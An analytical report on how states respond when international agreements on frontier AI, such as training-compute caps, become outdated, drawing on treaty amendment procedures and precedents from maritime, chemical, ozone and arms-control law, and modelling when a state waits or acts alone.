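# Unilateral national action when international agreements on frontier AI fall behind the technology

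## What it means for an agreement to fall behind a technology

International agreements regulate many technologies whose effects cross borders, including nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, satellites and narcotic drugs. Negotiators write the terms for the technology that exists at the time. Because the technology keeps changing and amendment is slow, a state can end up bound by rules that no longer serve their purpose. It can then wait for new rules, interpret the old ones more broadly, withdraw from them, or make its own. States may soon face that choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap the computing power used to train such models, and the technology those drafts would regulate is changing quickly.

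The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic law of activity in orbit, is a simple example. It was agreed less than ten years after the first satellite went up, and *Out of sight, out of mind?* (Zannoni, 2022) observes that its drafters did not foresee, and perhaps could not have foreseen, how much debris would one day circle the Earth. A 2023 commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) notes that the space treaties are hard to apply to some questions about debris and do not address others, notably the protection of the environment for its own sake. The 1967 treaty is still in force, and no state had to break it for this growing hazard to fall largely outside its coverage.

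*When law finally arrives, technology already moved on* (Kulesza, 2026) describes a problem of timing. Harm occurs, people demand action, negotiators draft a rule, states ratify it, and by then the harm has taken a different form. But a slow rule can still be a good one, so slowness alone is not quite the problem. The useful notion is *misfit*, the state of an agreement whose terms no longer do what the parties wrote them to do because the technology has changed. Misfit is different from cheating and from a new government's dislike of its predecessor's bargain. A party that secretly builds forbidden missiles, for example, has broken an agreement that may still fit the technology.

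### What a treaty binds a state to

A treaty is a written agreement that creates obligations between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and later ratifying it once they have whatever approval their constitutions require. In *Treaty Stasis*, Israel (2014), then a lawyer at the US State Department, counted 103 parties to the Outer Space Treaty and 13 to the Moon Agreement of 1979. None of the most active space-faring states were among the 13, so the Moon Agreement places no obligations on the states that can reach the Moon.

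Leaving a treaty is harder than declining to join one. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) sets out its main articles on exit. A party may withdraw as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party may also withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. New technology that merely makes a treaty less useful falls far short of that test.

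A binding agreement creates a legal duty, so a breach is a wrong that other states can name and respond to, for instance with sanctions or by going to the UN Security Council. But this does not mean that anyone can force a powerful state to comply. In the case Finke works through, an AI treaty between the NATO members and China, the great powers would face only minor material penalties for a breach and would keep the treaty mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation.

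In a voluntary declaration, a government states what it intends to do. If it later does otherwise, it may look unreliable, but it has broken no law. Most international texts on AI are voluntary. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas), which describes the position in 2024, lists among them the recommendations of the OECD and UNESCO, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations from the AI Safety Summits, and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The first binding instruments came in 2024. They were the European Union's AI Act, which is legislation for the Union's own market, and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

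The voluntary texts can still be useful. Israel gives the example of satellites that photograph the Earth, a politically divisive capability when it appeared. In 1986 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted non-binding principles on it, immediately establishing a worldwide consensus that a treaty would have built one ratification at a time. But the principles rested on four binding space treaties that had already settled who owns a space object, which state has jurisdiction over it and who pays for damage. Frontier AI has declarations but no comparable treaties beneath them, so the precedent applies only in part.

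### Frontier AI and the counting of compute

Developers make a frontier model by *training* it. A computer runs through an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers that together determine its output. All of this is arithmetic, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works.) For language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

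training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A *compute threshold* is a quantity of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden. It appeals to negotiators because it is a single number, developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and large amounts of compute require chips, buildings and electricity that are difficult to hide. Its drawback is that compute is an input, while governments worry about what models can do. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amounts now in common use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained under it.

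### Five kinds of misfit

Complaints in this area usually take the form that law lags behind technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds some insight in the metaphor but objects that it turns law and technology into two objects at measurable stages of progress, without explaining why new technology causes legal trouble at all. Her own explanation starts from conduct. Technology extends what people can do, and legal problems arise when people begin to do things that nobody had in mind when the rules were written down. She sorts the problems into four categories, which she illustrates from railways and in vitro fertilisation in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007):

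- A new activity may need special laws, as the physical dangers of railways did.
- It may be uncertain how existing law applies. Was an embryo in a laboratory a person, or property, or something else?
- Existing rules may take in too much or too little. Carriers had a general duty to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which is impractical by train.
- A rule may have lost its justification. Courts presumed that a right to cross someone's land was personal to its holder unless the holder owned property nearby, a presumption that made little sense once the holder was a railway company.

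These examples come from domestic law, where a legislature can amend a statute by majority vote and a court can settle doubts about how it applies. Treaties mostly lack both remedies. They also require the parties to check on one another, and some states stay outside them. Neither weakness has a close parallel in domestic law. Crootof's *Jurisprudential space junk* deals specifically with treaties and new technologies. The five kinds of misfit below are this report's adaptation of Bennett Moses's four categories above to agreements that limit a dangerous technology.

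- *The new activity is not covered.* Satellite operators fill useful orbits with debris, under treaties whose drafters did not have it in view.
- *A number is at the wrong level.* A cap on training compute stays where the negotiators put it, while developers learn to reach the same capability with a third of the compute.
- *The aim can be reached by a route that the text does not mention.* A chemist alters a molecule, and the new drug has the effect of a banned one but appears on none of the UN lists.
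- *Verification stops working.* Inspectors watch the large data centres, and developers find a way to train across many small ones.
- *An outsider gains the capability.* A state that never joined acquires enough chips to train a model at the parties' own limit.

A fixed cap on training compute can become too loose as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty sets the cap at L, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, so that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a training run at the cap yields what would have taken L × 3<sup>*t*</sup> when the treaty was signed. After two years that is nine times the cap, even if every party complies fully. A cap can also become too strict if models that pose no special danger come to use large amounts of compute, because it would then forbid work that nobody meant to restrict.

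An agreement that caps training compute can fall behind because the cap has become too high or because the agreement omits another route to the same capability. These failures can look alike from outside, since the forbidden capability appears either way, but they need different repairs. If better algorithms reduce the training compute needed, the parties can lower the cap. Lowering it does much less against a developer who gets the extra capability without changing training, by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. To address that, the parties would have to rewrite what the agreement covers.

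Verification can fail because the same equipment can serve two purposes. An analysis of attempts to control anti-satellite weapons, published by the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2024), lists verification as one of four recurring obstacles, along with elusive definitions, the difficulty of attributing an attack and the conflicting interests of the states concerned. Technology can make verification harder. For example, engineers want to build spacecraft that clear debris by gripping dead satellites and dragging them out of orbit. Such a craft may well be able to do the same to a working satellite, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell whether it was meant for clearing debris or for use as a weapon.

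When a non-signatory's progress causes an agreement to fall behind, the whole text may still be correct. *International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019) separates the direct effects of technology on law, through new entities and new behaviour, from the indirect effects, through changed incentives. The non-signatory's progress belongs mainly with the indirect effects, because the parties' obligations are unchanged but they now have more to lose by keeping them. In Finke's example, a non-signatory that was well behind obtains the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build the facilities. Building them need not take long, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to figures Finke takes from the research group Epoch AI. Finke also thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties is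 a likely case in which a state could plead a fundamental change of circumstances.

A list of misfits can make them seem more common than they are. Bennett Moses describes the legal problems that stem from technological change as "relatively rare and quite specific". Most old rules apply to new devices without difficulty; a Massachusetts court, for example, treated a name typed at the end of an email like one at the end of a telegram. The five misfits leave out her second category, uncertainty, because a vague rule may adapt better than an exact one. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) finds international law remarkably resilient to new technology in practice, and argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from a rule can hinder its application to things its drafters had not seen. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which participants, according to Canfil's 2020 draft, wrote some 280,000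 words defending their legal opinions. The draft compares the experiment with what happened in chemical weapons law when "super tear gas" and the nerve agent novichok appeared. If the argument holds for AI, it is a problem for compute thresholds, which are about as exact as a rule can be. Their exactness lets an inspector apply them, but it may also make them go out of date.

### Loosening, tightening and claiming

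Unilateral action here means a measure that one state takes on its own authority in a matter that an international agreement covers or was meant to cover. It can take three forms. *Loosening* means escaping a limit, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. *Tightening* means imposing a stricter limit than the agreement requires, for example by banning a new drug at home before the UN lists it. *Claiming* means asserting a right on a point that the rules leave open. In 2015, for example, the US Congress gave American citizens rights to whatever they mine from asteroids, although the Outer Space Treaty has no specific rule on asteroid mining.

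Unilateral responses to an outdated treaty can have opposite effects, so grouping them together is misleading. If a treaty caps training runs at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and algorithms then improve substantially, one party might decide that the cap has become pointless, withdraw, and train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Another might decide that the cap has become too generous and forbid its own companies to exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the cap guards against a real danger, the withdrawal increases that danger and the stricter national rule reduces it. Evidence that unilateral measures become more common as treaties age would therefore not show whether the world had become safer.

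A measure's direction is defined relative to the agreed limit, and it is a rougher guide to safety than the example suggests. Loosening may do little harm if the limit now covers harmless work, and tightening may achieve little if developers move abroad. The effect of claiming depends on what the state claims a right to do. Some measures are also restrictive in one respect but not in another. For example, a government may restrict the sale of AI chips abroad without limiting what its own companies train with them.

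The phrase "was meant to cover" in the definition matters for frontier AI because no binding international limit on frontier training appears to be in force. Compute caps were still proposals when Finke wrote in July 2026. Two months earlier, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) treated it as an open question whether treaties could or should govern something as widespread as AI, and recommended narrower agreements on particular problems such as autonomous weapons. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by two law professors in Hong Kong, argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate the risk of human extinction. Even if governments accepted that reasoning, which is far from certain, a general duty would not by itself supply a threshold or a system of inspection. The evidence on AI therefore consists of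 voluntary commitments, looser contacts such as the US–China dialogue on AI, national rules, and draft agreements that no state has yet had the chance to keep or break.

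## How agreements are updated, and how long it takes

An outdated agreement may need only a new number or may need new text. Many treaties have separate procedures for these two kinds of change, and one procedure can be more than ten years faster than another. Much of the difference arises because the older procedures treat a state that does nothing as having refused the change, while some of the faster ones treat it as having accepted.

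### Amendment with ratification

The ordinary way to change a treaty is to repeat the process that made it, including ratification. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, still changes its founding convention this way. Two-thirds of its Assembly must vote for an amendment, which takes effect for all members twelve months after two-thirds of them have accepted it (IMO, 1993).

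In November 1991 the Assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted to give one of its existing committees a place in the organization's convention. That amendment (IMO, 1991) took effect in December 2008, seventeen years later. The next one, in IMO's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993), took nine years. A register of maritime treaties lists a further set, IMO's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* (2021), as not yet in force. Governments had little reason to fight over a committee's standing, so the most likely explanation for the seventeen-year delay is that few of them had a pressing reason to act.

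Safety rules were also hard to update. According to *Conventions*, the IMO's account of its treaties, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, so the number required rose as more countries joined. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included the amendments.

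### Tacit acceptance at sea

The 1974 convention reversed the meaning of silence. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act* (1951) reprints the article in question, and the steps for changing most of the technical annex are these:

1. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the governments present and voting.
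3. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee so decides, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
4. Six months later it takes effect for every party except those that objected.

Under *tacit acceptance*, an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. In a convention with 100 parties, 34 would have to object to stop an amendment, whereas the old rule required 67 to accept it. Government inaction, which blocked the amendments of the 1960s, now allows amendments to pass. The IMO says that they generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. One set covering life-saving equipment, published by the UK government (2020), was accepted on 1 July 2015 and took legal effect on 1 January 2016.

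The procedure does not cover changes to the convention's main articles or the first chapter of its annex, which two-thirds of the parties must still expressly accept. A government that objects to a new rule is not bound by it, but other governments then no longer have to honour its ships' safety certificates on the point in dispute.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. A newly invented nerve agent is therefore already illegal as a weapon, but it may escape routine inspection until the parties add it to the schedules.

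The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to the lists. A party sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections, and an Executive Council of member states makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, it is approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change takes effect for all parties, normally 180 days after the formal notice.

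The Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, went through this procedure after a former Russian intelligence officer was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the lists in October 2018, and Russia later made its own proposal. The conference adopted additions in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. But a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the press in 1992, before the convention opened for signature. Most of the delay came before any state made a proposal, and a better voting rule would not have shortened that part.

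### Adjustments by vote, and lists by consensus

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has two procedures for changing which chemicals it controls and how strictly. To control a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty and ratify the amendment. To change the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, they need only an *adjustment*. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment six months before a meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, sends out the notice.

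A meeting in London in 1990 changed the Montreal Protocol by both adjustment and amendment. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) passed on 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment needed ratifications and took effect in August 1992, after more than two years. It also required more of governments, so the difference in procedure may not explain the whole gap. Going by the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the adjustments of December 1995 also took eight months, including two before the depositary sent out its notice.

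The Wassenaar Arrangement is quicker still on paper. Its members, about forty exporting states, keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) and agree to control their export. The arrangement is not a treaty, and a change to the lists has legal force only once each government puts it into national rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for lessons about AI, notes that Wassenaar members make decisions by consensus at annual meetings. A proposal can therefore pass within a year, but a single member can block it indefinitely. The paper reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists. Some members have since turned to national controls, including on chips.

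| Procedure | Who can block a change | Months from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification (IMO's founding convention) | Just over a third of members, by doing nothing | At least 114 and 211 in two cases |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS technical annex) | Just over a third of governments voting; after adoption, objections from over a third of parties or from half of world tonnage | At least 24 |
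| Change to the lists (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Just over a third of parties voting, once a party has objected | 20 for the Novichok agents |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Just over a third of parties voting, or half of either group of countries | At least 12; about 14 in 1990–91 and 1995–96 |
| List change by consensus (Wassenaar) | Any one member | Up to about 12, then national rules |

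The figures include any minimum notice required before a meeting, but not the bargaining before a formal proposal. Even without that bargaining, the fast procedures look slow compared with a technology that improves every month. At the earlier example's rate of 3x a year, a cap on training compute would become 3.6 times as permissive during a 14-month procedure.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an agreement that kept up. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the halons used in fire extinguishers. The original 1987 text would have only halved CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the 1992 adjustments as binding on all parties. Between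 1990 and 2018 the parties adjusted the treaty at seven meetings and amended it at five.

Scientific panels gave the parties a reason to act. Since 1990 the parties have had to reassess the controls at least every four years, with expert panels reporting on the ozone layer and on the cost and availability of substitutes. Any adjustment must be based on one of these assessments. This made it harder for a government to claim that a cut was technically impossible when engineers, many from the industries concerned, had just reported that it could be done. The assessments also made the parties reconsider the controls regularly, and there was no similar process for the Novichok agents.

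The industry was unusually easy to persuade. A handful of chemical companies, the largest of which was the American firm DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs and were also best placed to make the replacements. A ban therefore gave them a new market to replace the one they lost, and a worldwide rule meant that no foreign competitor could keep selling cheap CFCs. Because the main producers could gain from stricter limits, their governments had less reason to oppose them.

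States that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from these states from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and, unless they objected to the list, ban imports of those products from outsiders. For any given chemical, the treaty also treats a state as an outsider if it has joined but has not agreed to the controls on that chemical. A party could therefore decline to ratify an amendment, but it risked being shut out of trade in whatever the amendment covered. An outsider that showed it fully complied with the limits could get an exemption, so the restrictions mainly penalized states for not complying rather than for not joining.

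Developing countries with low consumption could delay the original controls by ten years. A fund set up in 1990 and financed by industrial countries has since spent billions of dollars helping them change over. Under the treaty, their capacity to comply depends on that help, and a country that cannot meet its obligations because the help has fallen short may notify the secretariat. The ordinary non-compliance procedure then stays on hold until the parties have met to consider the case. Without this clause, such a government would have had to either break the treaty or leave it.

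By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol. States that wanted to move faster could do so without leaving, because the treaty expressly allows any party to take stricter measures than it requires. Some had acted before the treaty existed, and its preamble mentions national and regional controls on CFCs already in place in 1987. Unilateral action on ozone therefore mostly tightened controls, as the treaty itself did.

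The replacements for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because the treaty did not cover HFCs, the parties had to amend it, which is the slower procedure. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Its limits on production in industrial countries fall in steps to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036. According to the text that the Government of Canada publishes, the amendment also lets the parties use the faster adjustment procedure to revise the warming values they use to count these gases.

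These arrangements all operated together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The parties were also lucky that no government thought its security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any germ or toxin that has no peaceful justification. Because the ban is general, advances in biology do not make it outdated as easily as they would a numerical limit. But the convention lacks a way to check compliance. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it.

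From 1995 the parties tried to fix this by negotiating a protocol on declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's draft and said that further changes would not help. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to American concern about proprietary information. American officials also argued that inspections would endanger biodefence work and still fail to catch a determined cheat. This last objection has some force, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also produce biological weapons. The talks required consensus and collapsed within weeks, and the convention still has no inspectors.

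The consensus rule was only part of the reason the protocol failed. The other states could lawfully have concluded it among themselves, but they chose not to go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. Industry's incentives were also the opposite of those in the ozone case. CFC makers could sell a substitute, whereas drug companies would have opened their plants to foreign inspectors and received little in return. A better update procedure would have brought the draft to a vote sooner, but American companies and laboratories would still have had as much to lose.

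### The price of a fast procedure

Where updating worked, governments had already agreed on the aim and used the fast procedure only for narrow changes, such as to a limit, a list or a technical standard. No single state could block a change, as one can under Wassenaar. The chemical and ozone treaties also had standing bodies that worked on proposals between the large meetings. Some of these features may be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since states that already trust one another and want the same thing are more willing to be outvoted.

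The main objection to fast procedures is that a state which accepts one gives up part of its veto over its own future obligations, and a major power may refuse to join on those terms. A current dispute at the IMO tests this objection. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. The framework would amend MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. According to IMO guidance on the framework, tacit acceptance can bring such an amendment into force as little as sixteen months after adoption.

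Those sixteen months have still not begun for the framework. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the international shipowners' association BIMCO, explains how the procedure itself came into dispute in October 2025. Tacit acceptance had been the norm for fifty years, mostly for uncontroversial technical changes. This amendment would also create a large fund, and some states proposed requiring governments to accept it expressly. Before anyone could vote on that proposal, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reported that the United States had threatened tariffs and port taxes before the meeting.

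In a formal submission to the IMO in March 2026, the United States called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). On 4 December 2026 members postponed the decision a second time, although most countries backed the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the supporters include the EU, China and Brazil, and that the compromise text now under discussion is weaker than the framework. Critics in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) expect nothing to take effect before 2030.

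Tacit acceptance made the conflict happen earlier here, because a government that dislikes a measure must fight it before adoption if silence afterwards will count as consent. Still, the case is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. The same American paper rejects any carbon levy or fund whatever the procedure, so the United States would presumably have opposed the framework under slower rules too. An objecting state could also have stayed legally outside the new rule, though its ships would probably still have been subject to it in the ports of states that had accepted it.

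An opt-out of that kind would work poorly for a cap on frontier training. If the country with the most AI chips could object to a lower cap and keep the old one, the others would have little reason to accept the cut. A vote that binds everybody solves this but requires a major power to commit to more when it joins. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than in most other fields, and therefore to want a plausible way out. He also thinks they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

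The ozone parties partly addressed this problem through their voting rule. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the votes of parties that together accounted for at least half of the consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could jointly block one. In 1990 the London Amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that test with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years, although the new fund probably attracted them at least as much as the new voting rule.

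## Why a state decides to act alone

A government that thinks an agreement has become outdated rarely acts alone at once. It first has to establish that the agreement is failing, which is hard when the evidence is mixed. It then estimates how likely the other parties are to agree on an update, and how soon. It weighs that prospect against what its own measures could achieve, taking into account the retaliation, lost trust and domestic opposition they would cause. Meanwhile it watches its rivals, who may be making the same calculation. Scholars have mostly studied these steps separately. Much of their work concerns clauses that negotiators include to give a dissatisfied party an alternative to breaking the agreement.

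### Clauses for an uncertain future

The simplest such clause is an expiry date. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which states sign an agreement without knowing how its gains will be divided. They learn this from experience, and a fixed term lets them renegotiate using what they have learned. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for a fixed term. *Noise*, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, weakens the case because the parties learn less in the same time. Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose parties chose an initial term of 25 years. Noise would probably be heavy under a cap on training compute. If AI accidents became rarer after the cap took effect, the parties could not easily tell whether the cap or better engineering was responsible.

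Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, adds that states use fixed terms more when they are averse to risk and less when such terms are costly. In the random sample of agreements behind Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have an end date. Uncertainty may not be the only reason, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also has a significant influence. When an agreement has an end date, a dissatisfied government has a definite point to wait for.

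An *escape clause* lets a party suspend an obligation for a time without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied the one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) summarizes their argument that a government using the clause had to compensate the trading partners it hurt or accept an equivalent amount of retaliation, which discouraged casual use. Without a penalty, governments would use the clause whenever an industry complained, but if the penalty were too severe, a government under real pressure would break the rules or leave. Such a clause suits trade because both sides can express the loss in money, but no comparable measure exists for what a rival loses when one state trains a model above an agreed cap.

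Withdrawal clauses are more common than escape clauses. According to Koremenos's opening chapter, the average agreement has only a withdrawal clause. Helfer describes these clauses as insurance. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly risks less by joining, so more governments join, and they may accept stricter terms. But if parties come to expect that others will leave, they have less reason to invest in complying. Notice periods are one remedy. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that long notice makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely, drawing partly on *Exit, No Exit*, a study of withdrawal clauses by Koremenos and Nau (2010). Many treaties require long notice. Finke places four months' notice at only the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

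*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2018) models how uncertainty about future domestic policy affects international cooperation. This uncertainty makes cooperation attractive, but it also means that a state may later renege, which lowers the best initial level of cooperation. That level is still never low enough to remove all risk of exit. On this reasoning, an agreement that nobody would ever want to leave is probably too weak. Prohibiting exit is not a reliable solution. Helfer notes that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no withdrawal clause, and returned soon afterwards.

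### What inspectors would learn

A government's decision also depends on whether it can tell that the others are complying. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why this is difficult. Each side needs transparency to be sure that the other is keeping to the limits, but transparency can also reveal weaknesses that the other could exploit in an arms race or a war.

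Foreign inspectors might visit a data centre to confirm that no training run there exceeds a cap. If they see very little, they cannot rule out cheating, but if they see enough to be certain, they may also learn how the host country designs its models or how much computing power its armed forces could call on. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that would reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow. An agreement that once met this condition can stop meeting it when the technology changes, for example if inspectors have to enter many small sites instead of a few large ones.

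Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this reasoning to dual-use technology. They argue that it matters how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike. If the technology is deeply integrated, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

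AI appears to do badly on both counts. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, and note that private industry and research organizations do most of the development. A cap on training compute avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to every large run, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would only have to measure the run, but they would still have to enter buildings that contain commercial and possibly military secrets.

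### A rule for waiting or acting

The rule below puts the choice into numbers. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the works above. A state waits for another year as long as

*p* × V<sub>new</sub> + (1 − *p*) × V<sub>old</sub> > V<sub>alone</sub> − K

where *p* is the chance that the parties update the agreement within the year. V<sub>new</sub> is the value to the state of an updated agreement, V<sub>old</sub> the value of the agreement as it stands, V<sub>alone</sub> the value of the state's own measures, and K the cost of acting alone. The left side is what the state can expect from waiting.

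Let V<sub>new</sub> = 10, V<sub>alone</sub> = 8 and K = 3, in arbitrary units, so acting alone is worth 8 − 3 = 5. The old agreement is worth 6 in the first year, and its value halves every year as the technology advances.

| Year | V<sub>old</sub> | Waiting, if *p* = 0.3 | Waiting, if *p* = 0.6 | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.05 | 6.6 | 5 |

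If the chance of an update is 30 per cent each year, the state waits for two years and acts alone in the third. This happens in about half of all cases (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), because in the other half the update arrives first. If the chance is 60 per cent, the state never acts alone, because waiting is worth 6 even when the old agreement has become worthless. In this example, the state will wait however outdated the agreement becomes if the yearly chance of an update is above 50 per cent.

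The state would act a year earlier if V<sub>old</sub> fell to a third of its previous value each year, because waiting would be worth only 4.4 in the second year. If V<sub>old</sub> still halved each year and *p* were 0.3, the state would also act in the second year with a K of 1, but would never act with a K of 5. A faster update procedure therefore makes unilateral action less likely by raising *p*. Anything that makes acting alone more burdensome also makes it less likely, by raising K, but if the agreement never improves, the state stays in one that has stopped working.

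### The fear of being second

The rule's most serious omission is the behaviour of rivals. A government may prefer waiting to acting and still act, because it fears that a rival will act first. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 25 per cent chance that a rival escapes the limit and leaves the state with nothing, while acting alone is still worth 5. This risk cuts the value of waiting by a quarter. With *p* at 0.3, the state now acts in the second year, when waiting is worth about 3.8. With *p* at 0.6, it acts in the third year, when waiting is worth 4.95, although without the risk it would never have acted.

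The fear can also reinforce itself, because a government that knows its rival is afraid has reason to raise its own estimate of the danger. Lamberth and Scharre consider reciprocity, the expectation that rivals will respond in kind, more important to arms control than whether an agreement is legally binding. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. States at war have much less to lose from a breakdown than parties to a peacetime cap, so Morrow's result probably overstates how quickly such a cap would collapse.

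Restraint can also break down by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German aircraft went off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint soon ended. Under a compute cap, an intelligence agency that overestimated the size of a foreign training run could set off a similar escalation.

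States fear being second mainly when they are considering loosening their limits. A state considering a stricter limit may well be pleased if its rival adopts one first, since it would then enjoy some of the extra safety while its own companies carried on as before, and so it is tempted to wait too long.

The rule is also crude because it covers only one year. It leaves out a state's option to wait and act alone the following year, which makes waiting more valuable. It also weighs all of K against a single year's benefit, which makes acting alone look worse than it is if the benefit lasts.

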